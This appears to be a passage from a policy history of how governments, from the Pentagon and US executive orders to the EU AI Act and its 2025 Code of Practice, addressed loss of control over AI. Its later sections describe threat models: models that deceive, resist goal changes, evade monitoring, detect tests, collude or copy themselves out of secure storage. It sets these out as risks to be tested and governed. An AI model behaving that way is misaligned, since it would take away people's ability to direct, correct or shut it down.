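The board, which had spent 15 months consulting experts, had asked for "human or automated" disengagement and had singled out "escalatory" behaviour. Neither phrase is in the final text. An automatic cut-off can act before a person has noticed a problem, and escalation was the part of the principle closest to catastrophic risk, since a system that escalates could start or widen a war. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, attributed most of the differences between the two versions to lawyers.

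President Trump gave civilian agencies a similar rule on 3 December 2020. The full title of *Executive Order 13960* (2020) refers to "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", but the word "trustworthy" never appears in the order's own provisions, which set out nine principles. Under the seventh, agencies should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" applications whose performance or results do not fit their intended use. Two of those three verbs also appear in the Pentagon's principles, which the order mentions with approval, so the shutdown provision probably came from the military.

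The order also had more force than the international texts. Agencies had to list their uses of AI, then either bring each one into line with the principles or plan to retire it. The deadlines were 60 days for guidance on the lists, 180 for the lists, 120 for the plans and 180 for carrying them out, or 540 days in all. Agencies only had to "strive" to meet the last deadline, within existing resources.

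The order does not apply to defence, national security or research and development. The Pentagon's principle partly covers defence, but it requires an off switch only for "deployed" systems, so neither text requires one for a system that escapes control in a laboratory. The research plan addresses that stage, but only as a subject for study.

### Whether the definition travelled

A 2022 comparison of policy documents concluded that the phrase "trustworthy AI" had spread much further than its definition and was losing its meaning through repetition. The documents mostly support this.

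| Text | Is "trustworthy" defined? | Provision for stopping or containing a system | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, April 2019 | yes | questions about a stop button | 3, barely |
| OECD and G20, 2019 | no | "capacity for human determination" | 2 |
| US research plan, June 2019 | no, but it lists qualities | containment that scales; confinement | 4 |
| "Governable" principle, February 2020 | word not used | disengage or deactivate | 2 |
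| ISO/IEC TR 24028, May 2020 | yes, differently | points where an operator can take over | 2 |
| Executive Order 13960, December 2020 | no | supersede, disengage or deactivate | 2 |
| OECD, revised 2024 | no | override, repair or decommission | 2 |

The loss of the definition may have mattered less for control than it seems. The Pentagon asked for an off switch without using the word "trustworthy". The OECD and G20 used the word in 2019 but did not ask for an off switch. A government that copied the full EU definition would have adopted a requirement for human oversight, but would not have committed to research on containment.

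The conclusion also suggests that other governments had taken the phrase from Europe, though the comparison describes this as uncertain for the United States. The 2019 plan adds to the doubt. NITRD reported "trustworthy AI systems" as a common theme in the responses to its request, which went out three months before the EU draft appeared. When the officials noted the growing demand for trustworthy AI, they credited the OECD and a 2018 statement by G7 ministers, not the EU. They also wanted assurance that a system "does exactly what it is supposed to do and no more", which is close to what American computer scientists meant by "trustworthy" in 1999.

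Some wording may have travelled the other way. In February 2019 an American executive order called for the country to "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies" and so realise their full potential. The G20 ministers used the same phrase for the same purpose four months later.

There is also some evidence of European influence. The officials summarised the 2018 responses in mid-2019, so they could have applied a newly fashionable label to older comments about fairness and accountability. The 2022 comparison also found that the phrase became common in American documents only after the EU draft. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that Americans were already using the word before Europeans made it a slogan. If so, American officials were partly using an older idea of their own, rather than stripping a European one of its content. Their 2019 list of what trustworthy AI requires,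 which includes safety, resilience, privacy and the avoidance of bias, resembles the one NIST later put in its risk framework.

By September 2021 even the EU was using the OECD's version of "trustworthy AI" abroad. In a joint statement in Pittsburgh, the EU and the United States promised to develop trustworthy AI and cited their support for the OECD principles to show their commitment, without mentioning the EU guidelines.

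## What systematic counts of the documents show

The texts in the preceding sections may not be typical of national AI strategies, or of the many lists of AI principles that companies, universities and professional bodies published. Several groups of researchers have tallied the contents of large collections of these documents. They found that safety, in some sense of the word, was a common subject. Their counts include very little about loss of control, mostly because they did not look for it.

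### National strategies

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies, 35 of them from 2017 to 2020, and recorded the passage that justified each code. They found support for research in 71 strategies and a call for ethical use of AI in 68. Four of their codes concern safety: "ensure safety and security", "safe and responsible AI", reliability, and "addresses safety and ethical risks". They report a notable rise in mentions of reliability after 2020 but give no headline totals for the four codes. They had no code for human control, loss of control or catastrophe.

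Another study sorted the contents of 31 strategies published between 2017 and 2021 into 13 functions of the state. All 31 strategies covered education and skilled staff. Ethics, regulation and research each appeared in 24, and national security in 8. Safety was not among the functions. The researchers grouped the functions into three themes, "development", "promotion" and "control", and used topic modelling to estimate each theme's share of each text. "Control" made up 39% of the collection and more than 70% of the Danish, Dutch, Estonian, German, New Zealand and Swedish strategies.

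The researchers behind those figures used "control" to mean the government's control over AI, through ethics codes, regulation, data rules and security policy. Estonia's strategy scores highly on this theme, although it contains little about whether people could stop an AI system.

Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, counted policy measures instead of documents. They found 1,829 in the strategies of 22 countries and the EU, ranging from 10 in Austria's to 219 in China's. Of these, 400 (21.9%) referred to responsibility, and 12.7% aimed to protect rights, freedoms or other interests of society. They report no category for loss of control, and their method would miss many discussions of it because it does not count warnings that come without a measure (level 3 on the five-level scale).

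*Investing in AI for social good* (Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés, 2022) searched the strategies of 15 EU members for investments with a stated budget and found 49, in 11 countries. Twelve were for education, eleven were general national funds and eight supported companies. The investment closest to safety was Denmark's 1.5 billion kroner (about €200 million) for cyber and information security. Four others paid for academic research, which might have included some work on safety.

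This study is more informative about level 4 than the others, because the researchers built their categories from the budget lines they found. A large fund for research on loss of control would probably have stood out. But the researchers could not have recorded discussion of loss of control that had no budget line, or research that a ministry funded outside its strategy.

Counts can differ widely even for a fairly clear term. Bradley and colleagues reviewed strategies from more than thirty states and found that a majority mentioned human rights, usually in passing. Faveri and Bhasin found human rights among the goals of only 23 of 74 strategies. The two reviews used different samples and different criteria. Bradley and colleagues counted any explicit reference, while Faveri and Bhasin asked whether a government had made human rights a goal. Counts of "safety" probably depend even more on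 what reviewers decide to count, because the term is vaguer.

*How countries write their AI futures*, a more recent article by Antoine and Chalmers for LSE Business Review, scored the strategies of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, the workforce and climate, but not on safety. It found that countries do not follow an American, European or Chinese model: China's strategy fell into the same group as India's and Japan's, and America's into the same group as Brazil's and Bangladesh's. It used each country's latest strategy, which for the United States was the Action Plan of 2025.

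In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) looked for something close to loss of control in the strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and other public statements. They separated "proximate" safety, such as protection from disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" safety, which covers concentrated power, weaker human oversight and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. They rated attention to safety as high or medium-high in six of the thirteen national strategies and low in another six, but found sustained discussion of structural safety largely absent.

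These researchers had a category for the subject and read each document in full, so their negative result is evidence. But it concerns African governments, and the speeches and statements date from 2023 to 2026, so it can't show what ministries elsewhere wrote before 2020. "Structural" is also a broad category. A document could score well by discussing the power of large technology companies at length without mentioning machines that resist correction.

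### Lists of principles

Some researchers studied lists of AI principles, which are usually shorter than strategies and come from companies and campaign groups as well as governments. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 of these lists and, unusually, treated AGI and superintelligence as a separate topic. Most of the lists did not cover that topic. The principles of the software company SAP, for example, dealt with safety extensively but apparently left out AGI.

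They began with keywords chosen by hand for ten topics. They then used word vectors, which represent a word's typical use in news articles as a list of numbers, to find words with similar meanings. The similarity of two words with vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The researchers ranked candidate words for each keyword and kept those above the first one that clearly meant something else. They counted a topic as covered if any of the resulting words appeared in a list of principles.

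This keyword search works better for AGI than for human control, which the researchers placed under safety with words such as "test" and "validation". A company that promised to test its products would count the same as Japan's communications ministry, which made controllability a separate principle. Only four of the 27 texts came from governments or public bodies, too few to reveal much about national policy. One was the House of Lords committee's five-point AI code. The committee discussed superintelligence elsewhere in its inquiry, but the researchers searched only the code.

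Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, 18 of them from government agencies, and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Sixty documents (71%) mentioned "non-maleficence", a heading that combines safety and security with harm, precaution and bodily integrity. Thirty-four (40%) mentioned freedom or autonomy, which includes consent and choice. That heading would cover a patient's right to refuse an automated diagnosis, which is different from an engineer's ability to stop a system. None of the eleven principles covers human control of machines, AGI or extinction.

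In 2020, Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center found eight themes in AI principles, which Bradley and colleagues list. "Human control of technology" and "safety and security" are separate themes, roughly matching levels 2 and 1 on the five-level scale. None of the eight themes is AGI or loss of control.

The collections have kept growing, and a 2023 review by Corrêa and colleagues covers 200 guidelines. A larger collection makes the percentages more precise, but it provides no data on questions the coders didn't ask.

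| Study | Texts | Safety | Human control | AGI or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 strategies | four codes, no headline totals | no code | no code |
| Study of thirteen state functions | 31 strategies | no category | no category | no category |
| Djeffal and colleagues | 1,829 measures in 23 strategies | 12.7% protect rights and social interests | none reported | none reported |
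| Foffano and colleagues | 49 budget items in 15 strategies | one item, on cybersecurity | no category | no category |
| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 strategies | no theme | no theme | no theme |
| Iluobe and Selvan | 13 African strategies and the African Union's | high or medium-high in 6 of the 13 | part of "structural" safety | "structural" safety largely absent |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 guidelines | 71%, together with security and harm | no code | no code |
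| Fjeld and colleagues | AI principles | one of eight themes | one of eight themes | no theme |
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 lists of principles | one of ten topics | counted as safety | absent from most |

None of these studies reports robustness as a category of its own. Faveri and Bhasin's code for reliability comes closest.

### When a category is missing

The eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues identified do not mention loss of control or catastrophic risk, but some of the documents in their sample do. The sample includes eight texts discussed in the preceding sections: the two American documents of 2016, Cédric Villani's proposals for France, the House of Lords inquiry, the EU guidelines, the European Parliament's text on robotics, Japan's draft guidelines and India's discussion paper. Five of the eight are at level 3 or higher, which means that they at least mention loss of control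 or catastrophic risk. The sample also includes OpenAI's charter, whose main subject is AGI.

How much we can infer from a missing category depends on how the researchers chose their categories. Antoine and Chalmers chose eight themes and scored every strategy on them, so the lack of a ninth is not evidence about the texts. Faveri and Bhasin drew their codes from the documents, so they would almost certainly have created a code for a subject that filled a chapter in most strategies. But if only a handful of strategies had a paragraph on loss of control, they could easily have coded it under "addresses safety and ethical risks".

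Suppose, for illustration, that coders would create a separate code for such scattered paragraphs one time in ten. The code would then be missing 90% of the time if the paragraphs existed and 100% of the time if they did not, so its absence should reduce the odds that they exist by only a tenth. The codebook is reasonable evidence that loss of control was not a major theme of national strategies, but poor evidence that nobody mentioned it.

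### Sixteen documents on the five-level scale

The published counts do not answer the question, so the best available comparison comes from close reading. The table below collects ratings of sixteen documents by governments, parliaments and government advisers.

| Year | Document | Level | Main doubt about the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | US, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | 3 | 4 if watching for milestones counts as a measure |
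| 2016 | US, research plan | 4 | 3 if a measure needs a budget |
| 2017 | European Parliament, resolution on robotics | 2 | asks for research on long-term risks but does not name them |
| 2017 | Canada, strategy | 0 | based on a very short overview |
| 2017 | Japan, draft guidelines | 2 | includes shutdown but names no danger |
| 2017 | China, AI development plan | 2 | meaning of "robot alienation" |
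| 2018 | France, Villani's proposals | 3 | treats existential threats as speculation |
| 2018 | UK, House of Lords inquiry | 3 | 2 if reporting witnesses' views is not enough |
| 2018 | UK, AI Sector Deal | at least 1 | another passage could raise it |
| 2018 | UK, reply to the Lords | 2 | concerns single decisions about individuals |
| 2018 | India, discussion paper | at least 1 | another passage could raise it |
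| 2018 | Germany, strategy | at least 1 | another passage could raise it |
| 2019 | US, revised research plan | 4 | 3 if a measure needs a budget |
| 2019 | Russia, strategy | at least 1 | warns of general AI's effects without specifying them |
| 2019 | Estonia, strategy | at least 1 | another passage could raise it |
| 2020 | US, Executive Order 13960 | 2 | requires an off switch but names no danger |

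Five of the sixteen documents are at level 3 or 4, and all five come from the United States, France or Britain. The two at level 4 are versions of the same American research plan. The three at level 3 mention extreme risks but set them aside.

The number of documents at level 3 or higher changes little under the disputes listed in the table. A strict reader would move the Lords inquiry down to level 2, leaving four, and a generous reader might add China's plan, making six. The five ratings of "at least 1" are a larger source of uncertainty, because a single sentence in any of those documents could raise it to level 3 or higher. Such a sentence seems unlikely in Germany's document, because its ministries restricted their policy to "weak" AI, but Russia's officials did write about general AI and its possible negative consequences.

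Five of the sixteen documents mentioned loss of control, but that share may not hold for all early strategies, because the documents come mainly from large or influential countries and four of them are American. Even in a random sample, five out of sixteen would be compatible with a true share between about 14% and 56%.

### How to rate China's plan

China's plan is the hardest to rate because its rating depends on a two-word phrase, the "robot alienation" that the State Council promised to study. Whether the plan rates above level 2 depends on whether the phrase refers to a loss of control and whether a promise to study it counts as a concrete measure.

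The milder reading of "alienation", as robots malfunctioning or coming between people, fits the rest of the plan better than the Marxist one. Even the Marxist sense would not necessarily mean loss of control. Assembly-line workers may be alienated because they have no say in the pace a machine sets, but the factory's owner can still switch the machine off. The phrase would describe loss of control only if it meant the alienation of humanity as a whole from its machines, which is a still narrower reading.

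By the standard applied to the EU expert group's draft, China's plan can reach level 3 at most. The State Council promised to study a named danger, but that measure is no more specific than the draft's spending proposal, which was too vague for level 4.

Level 2 is still the better rating, because level 3 requires choosing the less likely meaning at two successive steps. That could change if one of the plan's drafters explained what "robot alienation" meant.

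### Limits of the counts and the ratings

Language restricts nearly every collection. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies that were not in English. The study of thirteen state functions omits seven for the same reason, including those of Brazil, Italy and Poland. Nobody knows whether the missing texts contain more or less about loss of control than the included ones. Translation also affects the remaining documents. The Chinese word *anquan* may be translated as either "safe" or "secure", so a count of the English words would partly measure the translator's preference.

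The choice of documents can affect the results more than the coding does. Foffano and colleagues included Villani's proposals as France's strategy, whereas the study of thirteen state functions excluded France because the scope of its text went beyond AI, and so lost one of the few documents at level 3. The American research plans were not national strategies by Dutton's definition, so a collection limited to such strategies could easily omit both documents at level 4. Length matters too, since Villani's 154 pages left far more room for a paragraph on existential threats than the Swedish strategy's 12.

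Zeng and colleagues give examples of ambiguous words. "Race" refers to an arms race in one list of principles and to discrimination in another. The Future of Life Institute wanted people to be very cautious about "self-improvement" in advanced AI, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asked its members to practise it. "Human-centric" is harder to interpret because its meaning isn't always clear from the context. Bradley and colleagues point out that it might mean putting people's rights first, keeping people involved in every AI process, or making people the focus of policy. Of these meanings, only keeping people involved in every AI process is close to human oversight.

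The term "explainable" has a similar problem. A study of twelve strategies, including the EU's, found that all of them considered explainable AI important, but many reduced it to technical transparency. With that kind of transparency, an engineer may be able to trace every step of a program that balances a power grid, while the operator on duty still can't tell whether to overrule it.

Finally, a strategy can mention a principle without committing to act on it. Of Faveri and Bhasin's 74 strategies, 68 endorsed ethical AI, but fewer than 30 proposed to focus on legislation and regulation. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* found a similar mismatch between ethical goals and regulatory plans, though it gives its sample only as "15-20" strategies. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, went further than most studies by examining how far people who develop and use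 AI put such principles into practice.

The five-level scale does not test whether anyone carried out a measure, so the revised American research plan is at level 4 even though it apparently had no dedicated programmes. Foffano and colleagues had two researchers code the documents separately and compare their results, a safeguard the scale lacks. A second reader would probably agree about Canada and the American research plans, but might well disagree about the Lords inquiry.

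## From the EU guidelines to rules for large models, 2020 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2024 the EU turned much of its expert group's voluntary guidelines into law. Officials designed the law for products with a known use, such as medical scanners and recruitment software, and then had to extend it to language models, which have no single intended use. The guidelines shaped most of the rules for products, but the rules for large models, including those on loss of control, drew mainly on other work.

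### The White Paper of February 2020

Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the European Commission in December 2019, had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. In that time the Commission instead produced a consultation document, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 19 February. It proposed binding rules only for "high-risk" applications. To count as high-risk, an application would normally have to belong to a listed sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and be used there in a dangerous way. A program that books hospital appointments would meet only the first condition. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would always count as high-risk.

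The expert group's guidelines supplied most of the proposed duties, which covered training data, records, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. More than 350 organisations took part in a trial of the group's assessment list, and their answers helped officials see where the law had gaps. Existing laws covered several of the guidelines' seven requirements, but in many sectors no law specifically dealt with transparency, traceability or human oversight.

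The Commission's White Paper gave four examples of oversight. A person could approve a decision before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or watch the system and press a stop button. Designers could also build in limits, such as making a driverless car stop when fog blocks its sensors. These examples put the White Paper at level 2 on the five-level scale.

Two of the Commission's positions made it hard to address loss of control. The Commission wrote that "humans determine and programme the goals" of an AI system, whereas the American research plan of 2016 had warned that a programmed goal may differ from the intended one. It also wanted to limit new rules to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". That limit was a sensible guard against overregulation, but nobody had a feasible solution for a system that resists correction.

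Two members of the expert group, Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, responded two months later in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had not consulted the group, had not waited for its final results, and had left members to read about the White Paper in the press. They approved of checking high-risk products before sale and of the attention to "mental safety risks". But they thought the division into high and low risk was too coarse, because successful applications move from one sector into another. Anything officials had not flagged as high-risk could then enter Europe unchecked.

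Their point about drift came close to the problem that language models later posed. Neither author mentioned AGI or the long-term risks that Metzinger had fought to keep in the guidelines a year earlier. They did object to the omission of autonomous weapons, although the Commission had explicitly excluded military AI.

### Seven requirements become legal duties

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the act as "a legal framework for trustworthy AI". According to the Commission, the preparatory work began with the creation of the expert group.

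In the impact assessment for the proposal, EU officials explained why voluntary principles were not enough. People harmed by an AI system could not enforce them, and no regulator had the power to check whether companies kept to them. Customers would also need an "extraordinary amount of time" to work out which promises applied to which product. Critics of "ethics washing" had made similar arguments in 2019. Officials also worried about the growing number of competing technical standards for "Trustworthy AI".

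The proposal replaced the White Paper's sector test with a list of specific uses, plus AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. It also revived some of the "red lines" that the expert group had removed. Public authorities could not use AI for some kinds of social scoring, police could use live facial recognition only in limited cases, and chatbots had to disclose that they were machines. The proposal still did not cover autonomous weapons.

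For high-risk systems, the seven requirements became duties of very unequal strength. The article numbers below are those of the final Act.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| human agency and oversight | people must be able to monitor, overrule and interrupt the system (Article 14) |
| technical robustness and safety | risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) |
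| privacy and data governance | quality of training data (Article 10); privacy left mostly to existing law |
| transparency | documentation, automatic logs, instructions (Articles 11 to 13) |
| diversity and fairness | checks for bias in the data (Article 10); a rights assessment by some users, added later (Article 27) |
| societal and environmental well-being | no general duty; voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) |
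| accountability | quality management, checks before sale, monitoring afterwards (Articles 17, 43 and 72) |

People who had worked on the guidelines noticed gaps in the proposal. In *AIA in-depth #3b*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation founded by three members of the expert group, asked for explicit duties to protect autonomy, privacy, non-discrimination, societal well-being and the environment. In *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, a response written with colleagues at the University of Birmingham, Smuha (2021) observed that the proposal gave form to "Lawful AI", the component that the guidelines had left to existing law.

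The duty of oversight went further than the guidelines in one respect, because it made the ability to stop a system a legal obligation. The expert group had only asked developers whether they had a stop button. AI systems that control safety in an electricity supply are on the high-risk list, so the maker of a program for balancing a power grid would have to let an engineer interrupt it. Under the final wording, the program must then halt "in a safe state". But the Act has no specific test for whether a system has learned to avoid being stopped. In the impact assessment, officials had described "autonomous behaviour" as working with little or no human intervention, which depends on how much people delegate to the system.

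European standards bodies were to turn these duties into detailed technical specifications, and a company that followed those specifications could presume it complied with the law. The trustworthy-AI framework supplied the concepts, many of the experienced people and a programme of standards for high-risk products.

### A model without an intended purpose

The proposal sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intended. A regulator would read the instructions and marketing, look for that use on the high-risk list, and apply the duties if it was there. This works for a program that ranks job applicants, but not for a language model that can rank applicants, write poems and explain chemistry, because the model's developer can truthfully say its purpose is to produce text.

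The problem already existed when the Commission published its proposal. OpenAI had offered outside developers access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, since June 2020. If a small company built a recruitment tool on GPT-3, the tool would be high-risk, and the company, as its provider, would have to document training data it had never seen and correct biases in a model it could not alter. OpenAI could do both, but would have no duties under the high-risk rules merely for supplying the model.

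This contradicted the European Commission's reasoning in its White Paper. The Commission had wanted each duty to fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, and had given developers as the example for risks that arise during development.

Sorting by purpose also assumes that danger comes from use. A model that could help people make a biological weapon, or copy itself to another computer during testing, might be dangerous before anyone sold a product based on it. The guidelines had assumed that present-day AI was "domain-specific", and the proposal applied the same assumption to the market.

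### The Council's repair and the arrival of ChatGPT

Member-state governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, first tried to avoid regulating general-purpose AI systems directly. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, suggested that these systems should not fall under the law by default, and that whoever gave one a high-risk purpose should take on the duties. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 open letter on AI safety, had asked lawmakers that summer to cover general-purpose systems directly. The governments moved in that direction under the French and Czech chairmanships of 2022.

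EU member states agreed on their position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022. Providers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements. Because those requirements assumed a known use, the Commission would first have to adapt them, within 18 months of the law's entry into force. A provider could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

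This repair drew entirely on the trustworthy-AI framework. It was an improvement because it moved some of the work from the small recruitment company to the model's developer. But it still defined the risk by the uses other companies might find for the model. A developer that excluded those uses in its instructions could have built an extremely capable system without having to check whether the system could evade human control.

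OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the governments agreed. By one widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million users two months later. Millions of people could now see that a single model had no fixed purpose, and many used it directly rather than through another company's product. Parliament had not yet settled its position, so its negotiators could respond.

Pressure also came from people worried about loss of control. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. In April twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two who led its work on the Act, replied with their own letter. They shared some of the concerns behind the call for a pause, though they did not endorse everything in it. They promised rules for very powerful AI and asked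 for an international summit.

### Parliament's position and the objections of three governments

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position introduced separate duties for "foundation models", a term researchers at Stanford University coined in 2021 for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, regardless of what products others later built on the models. They would also have to involve independent experts in testing.

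Developers had to test for several qualities, including "corrigibility", a term from research on the control of advanced AI, where it usually means that a system does not resist people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. Parliament did not define the word, and a court might have read it as just the ability to fix errors. Still, it was closer than anything in the 2019 guidelines to interruptibility, one of the topics that Bostrom had recommended to the White House.

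Parliament also wanted to write the guidelines into the law. A new article would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six of the seven requirements, all but accountability, for foundation models as well as finished systems. The trustworthy-AI framework therefore supplied general principles, while the specific duties for models came largely from newer research and from the shock of ChatGPT.

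The talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission nearly failed over foundation models in November 2023. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate applications, because the risk lay in how people used AI rather than in the technology itself. France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

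Commercial interest explains much of this, but the argument should still be judged on its merits. Regulation by use had been the Commission's principle from the start, and it spares developers of harmless models a lot of paperwork. It fails when a model's dangerous ability would reach thousands of products at once, because each company building on the model would have to find and fix a problem that only the developer could fix properly. It also fails for harm that occurs before any product exists. The paper proposed that developers publish descriptions of their models, which would have helped with the first problem but much less with the second.

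Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The final EU law of June 2024 sets light duties for developers of all general-purpose models, such as providing technical documentation and a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law made codes of practice, which the three governments had wanted, the normal way to comply with the binding duties that Parliament had wanted.

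The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) omits Parliament's article of general principles. Recital 27 lists the expert group's seven principles and describes them as non-binding. It asks developers to apply the principles to models "when possible" and to use them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

### How the compute threshold works

Negotiators needed a way to identify the most capable models before anyone had fully tested them. They chose the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations.

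For most language models, a common rule of thumb gives a good approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. Meta's Llama 3.1, in its largest version, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

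6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Llama 3, 70B version (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Llama 3.1, 405B version (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

The formula covers only the main training run, but legislators also counted fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. A developer whose main run reached 63% of the threshold could therefore still exceed it. Companies plan training runs long in advance and can usually tell whether they will exceed the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that they will. In 2016 the White House had only asked companies to keep the government informed of progress towards general AI.

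The computation used to train a model is a rough measure of its danger. If, for illustration, better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model as able as the large Llama would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 4.2 × 10²⁴ after two. By the second year it would fall below the threshold without being any safer. The European Union anticipated this problem by allowing its Commission to adjust the threshold and to designate a model below it based on factors such as the model's autonomy, tools and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

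None of these rules came from the 2019 guidelines, which gave no way to measure a model's general capability. The idea of using computation to trigger regulation came from research on frontier AI. An American executive order had already done this in October 2023, with a threshold for most models ten times higher than the EU's.

### What the recitals contain about control

The Act's main text defines systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm to, for example, health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act's clearest language about control is in recital 110, one of the stated reasons for the law, where legislators mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also list the risks of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", and of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city".

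Legislators attribute the list to "international approaches", and its wording points to two of them. The phrase about control and human intent comes from the declaration that governments signed at Britain's AI safety summit on 1 November 2023. The phrases about self-replication and harm to an entire city come from a code of conduct that the G7 had published two days earlier. France, Germany and Italy endorsed both texts, then argued less than three weeks later that risk lay only in applications.

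The EU had taken part in both negotiations, so the wording was not imposed on it. But it took up the idea again from a summit in Britain, not from its own expert group, which had cut its passage on the subject in 2019.

A recital can guide the interpretation of a law, but it creates no duties. Article 55 does, requiring developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Because the recital names problems of control and Article 55 attaches obligations to them, the Act is at level 4 on the five-level scale, up from level 2 for the 2021 proposal.

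### How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

The Act left the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu the chairs of the safety chapter described the result as a voluntary way to comply with binding obligations. They gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the advanced models it covered. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for such models, and the final version of 10 July has ten.

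*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Possible causes of loss of control include a model's deception, its resistance to having its goals changed, and its ability to improve itself.

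Nine people led the work on this chapter, and none had belonged to the EU expert group. One of the three chairs, Marietje Schaake, had tried to delete Mady Delvaux's warning about loss of control in 2016, when she was a member of the European Parliament. Another, Yoshua Bengio, was a pioneer of deep learning who had become one of the most prominent scientists warning about the danger.

For loss of control, a developer that signs the Code promises to:

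- write scenarios of how people might lose control of its model
- define measurable levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model has not reached
- test the model with up-to-date methods, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour
- estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be
- allow a safety margin for tests that miss an ability and safeguards that fail
- continue with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable
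- explain its decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office before release

The safety margin is needed because a test can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a developer decides that a model is unacceptable if it evades monitoring in more than 20% of trials, and allows five percentage points for abilities the test may have missed. A result of 17% would be too high, and the developer would have to hold back or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess it again. CSET explains that this process repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

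Samwald and colleagues were unusually specific about problems that earlier governments had left to research. They asked developers to consider whether a model can tell when it is being tested, evade oversight, or collude with other models. Their definition of "insider threats" covers both disgruntled employees and AI models that copy themselves out of secure storage. Developers must also estimate when a future model will exceed the highest level of risk their models have reached so far.

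Developers must normally give outside evaluators free access to the released model, to any written reasoning it produces, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A developer need not give this access if its model is about as safe as a suitable reference model. A model already on sale when the chapter appeared can serve as a reference without having gone through the new process, provided the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

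The larger weakness is that each developer proposes its own levels and decides what is acceptable. The AI Office can question the justification, but the Code sets no common limit, such as a maximum rate of escape in tests. Choosing one would have been hard in 2025, because evaluators had few reliable tests. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, listed the Code among several recent legal texts on loss of control and proposed a way to distinguish degrees of it. Apollo Research warned that policymakers still lacked a shared, usable understanding of the term. Charlotte Stix, the lead author, had earlier coordinated the EU expert group and brought that experience to work on loss of control.

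The timing of the assessment is also in some doubt. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says developers carry it out before each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. The Code itself requires the full process before release and after certain later changes. During development, lighter tests at points the developer chooses can be enough, unless their results show that more is needed.

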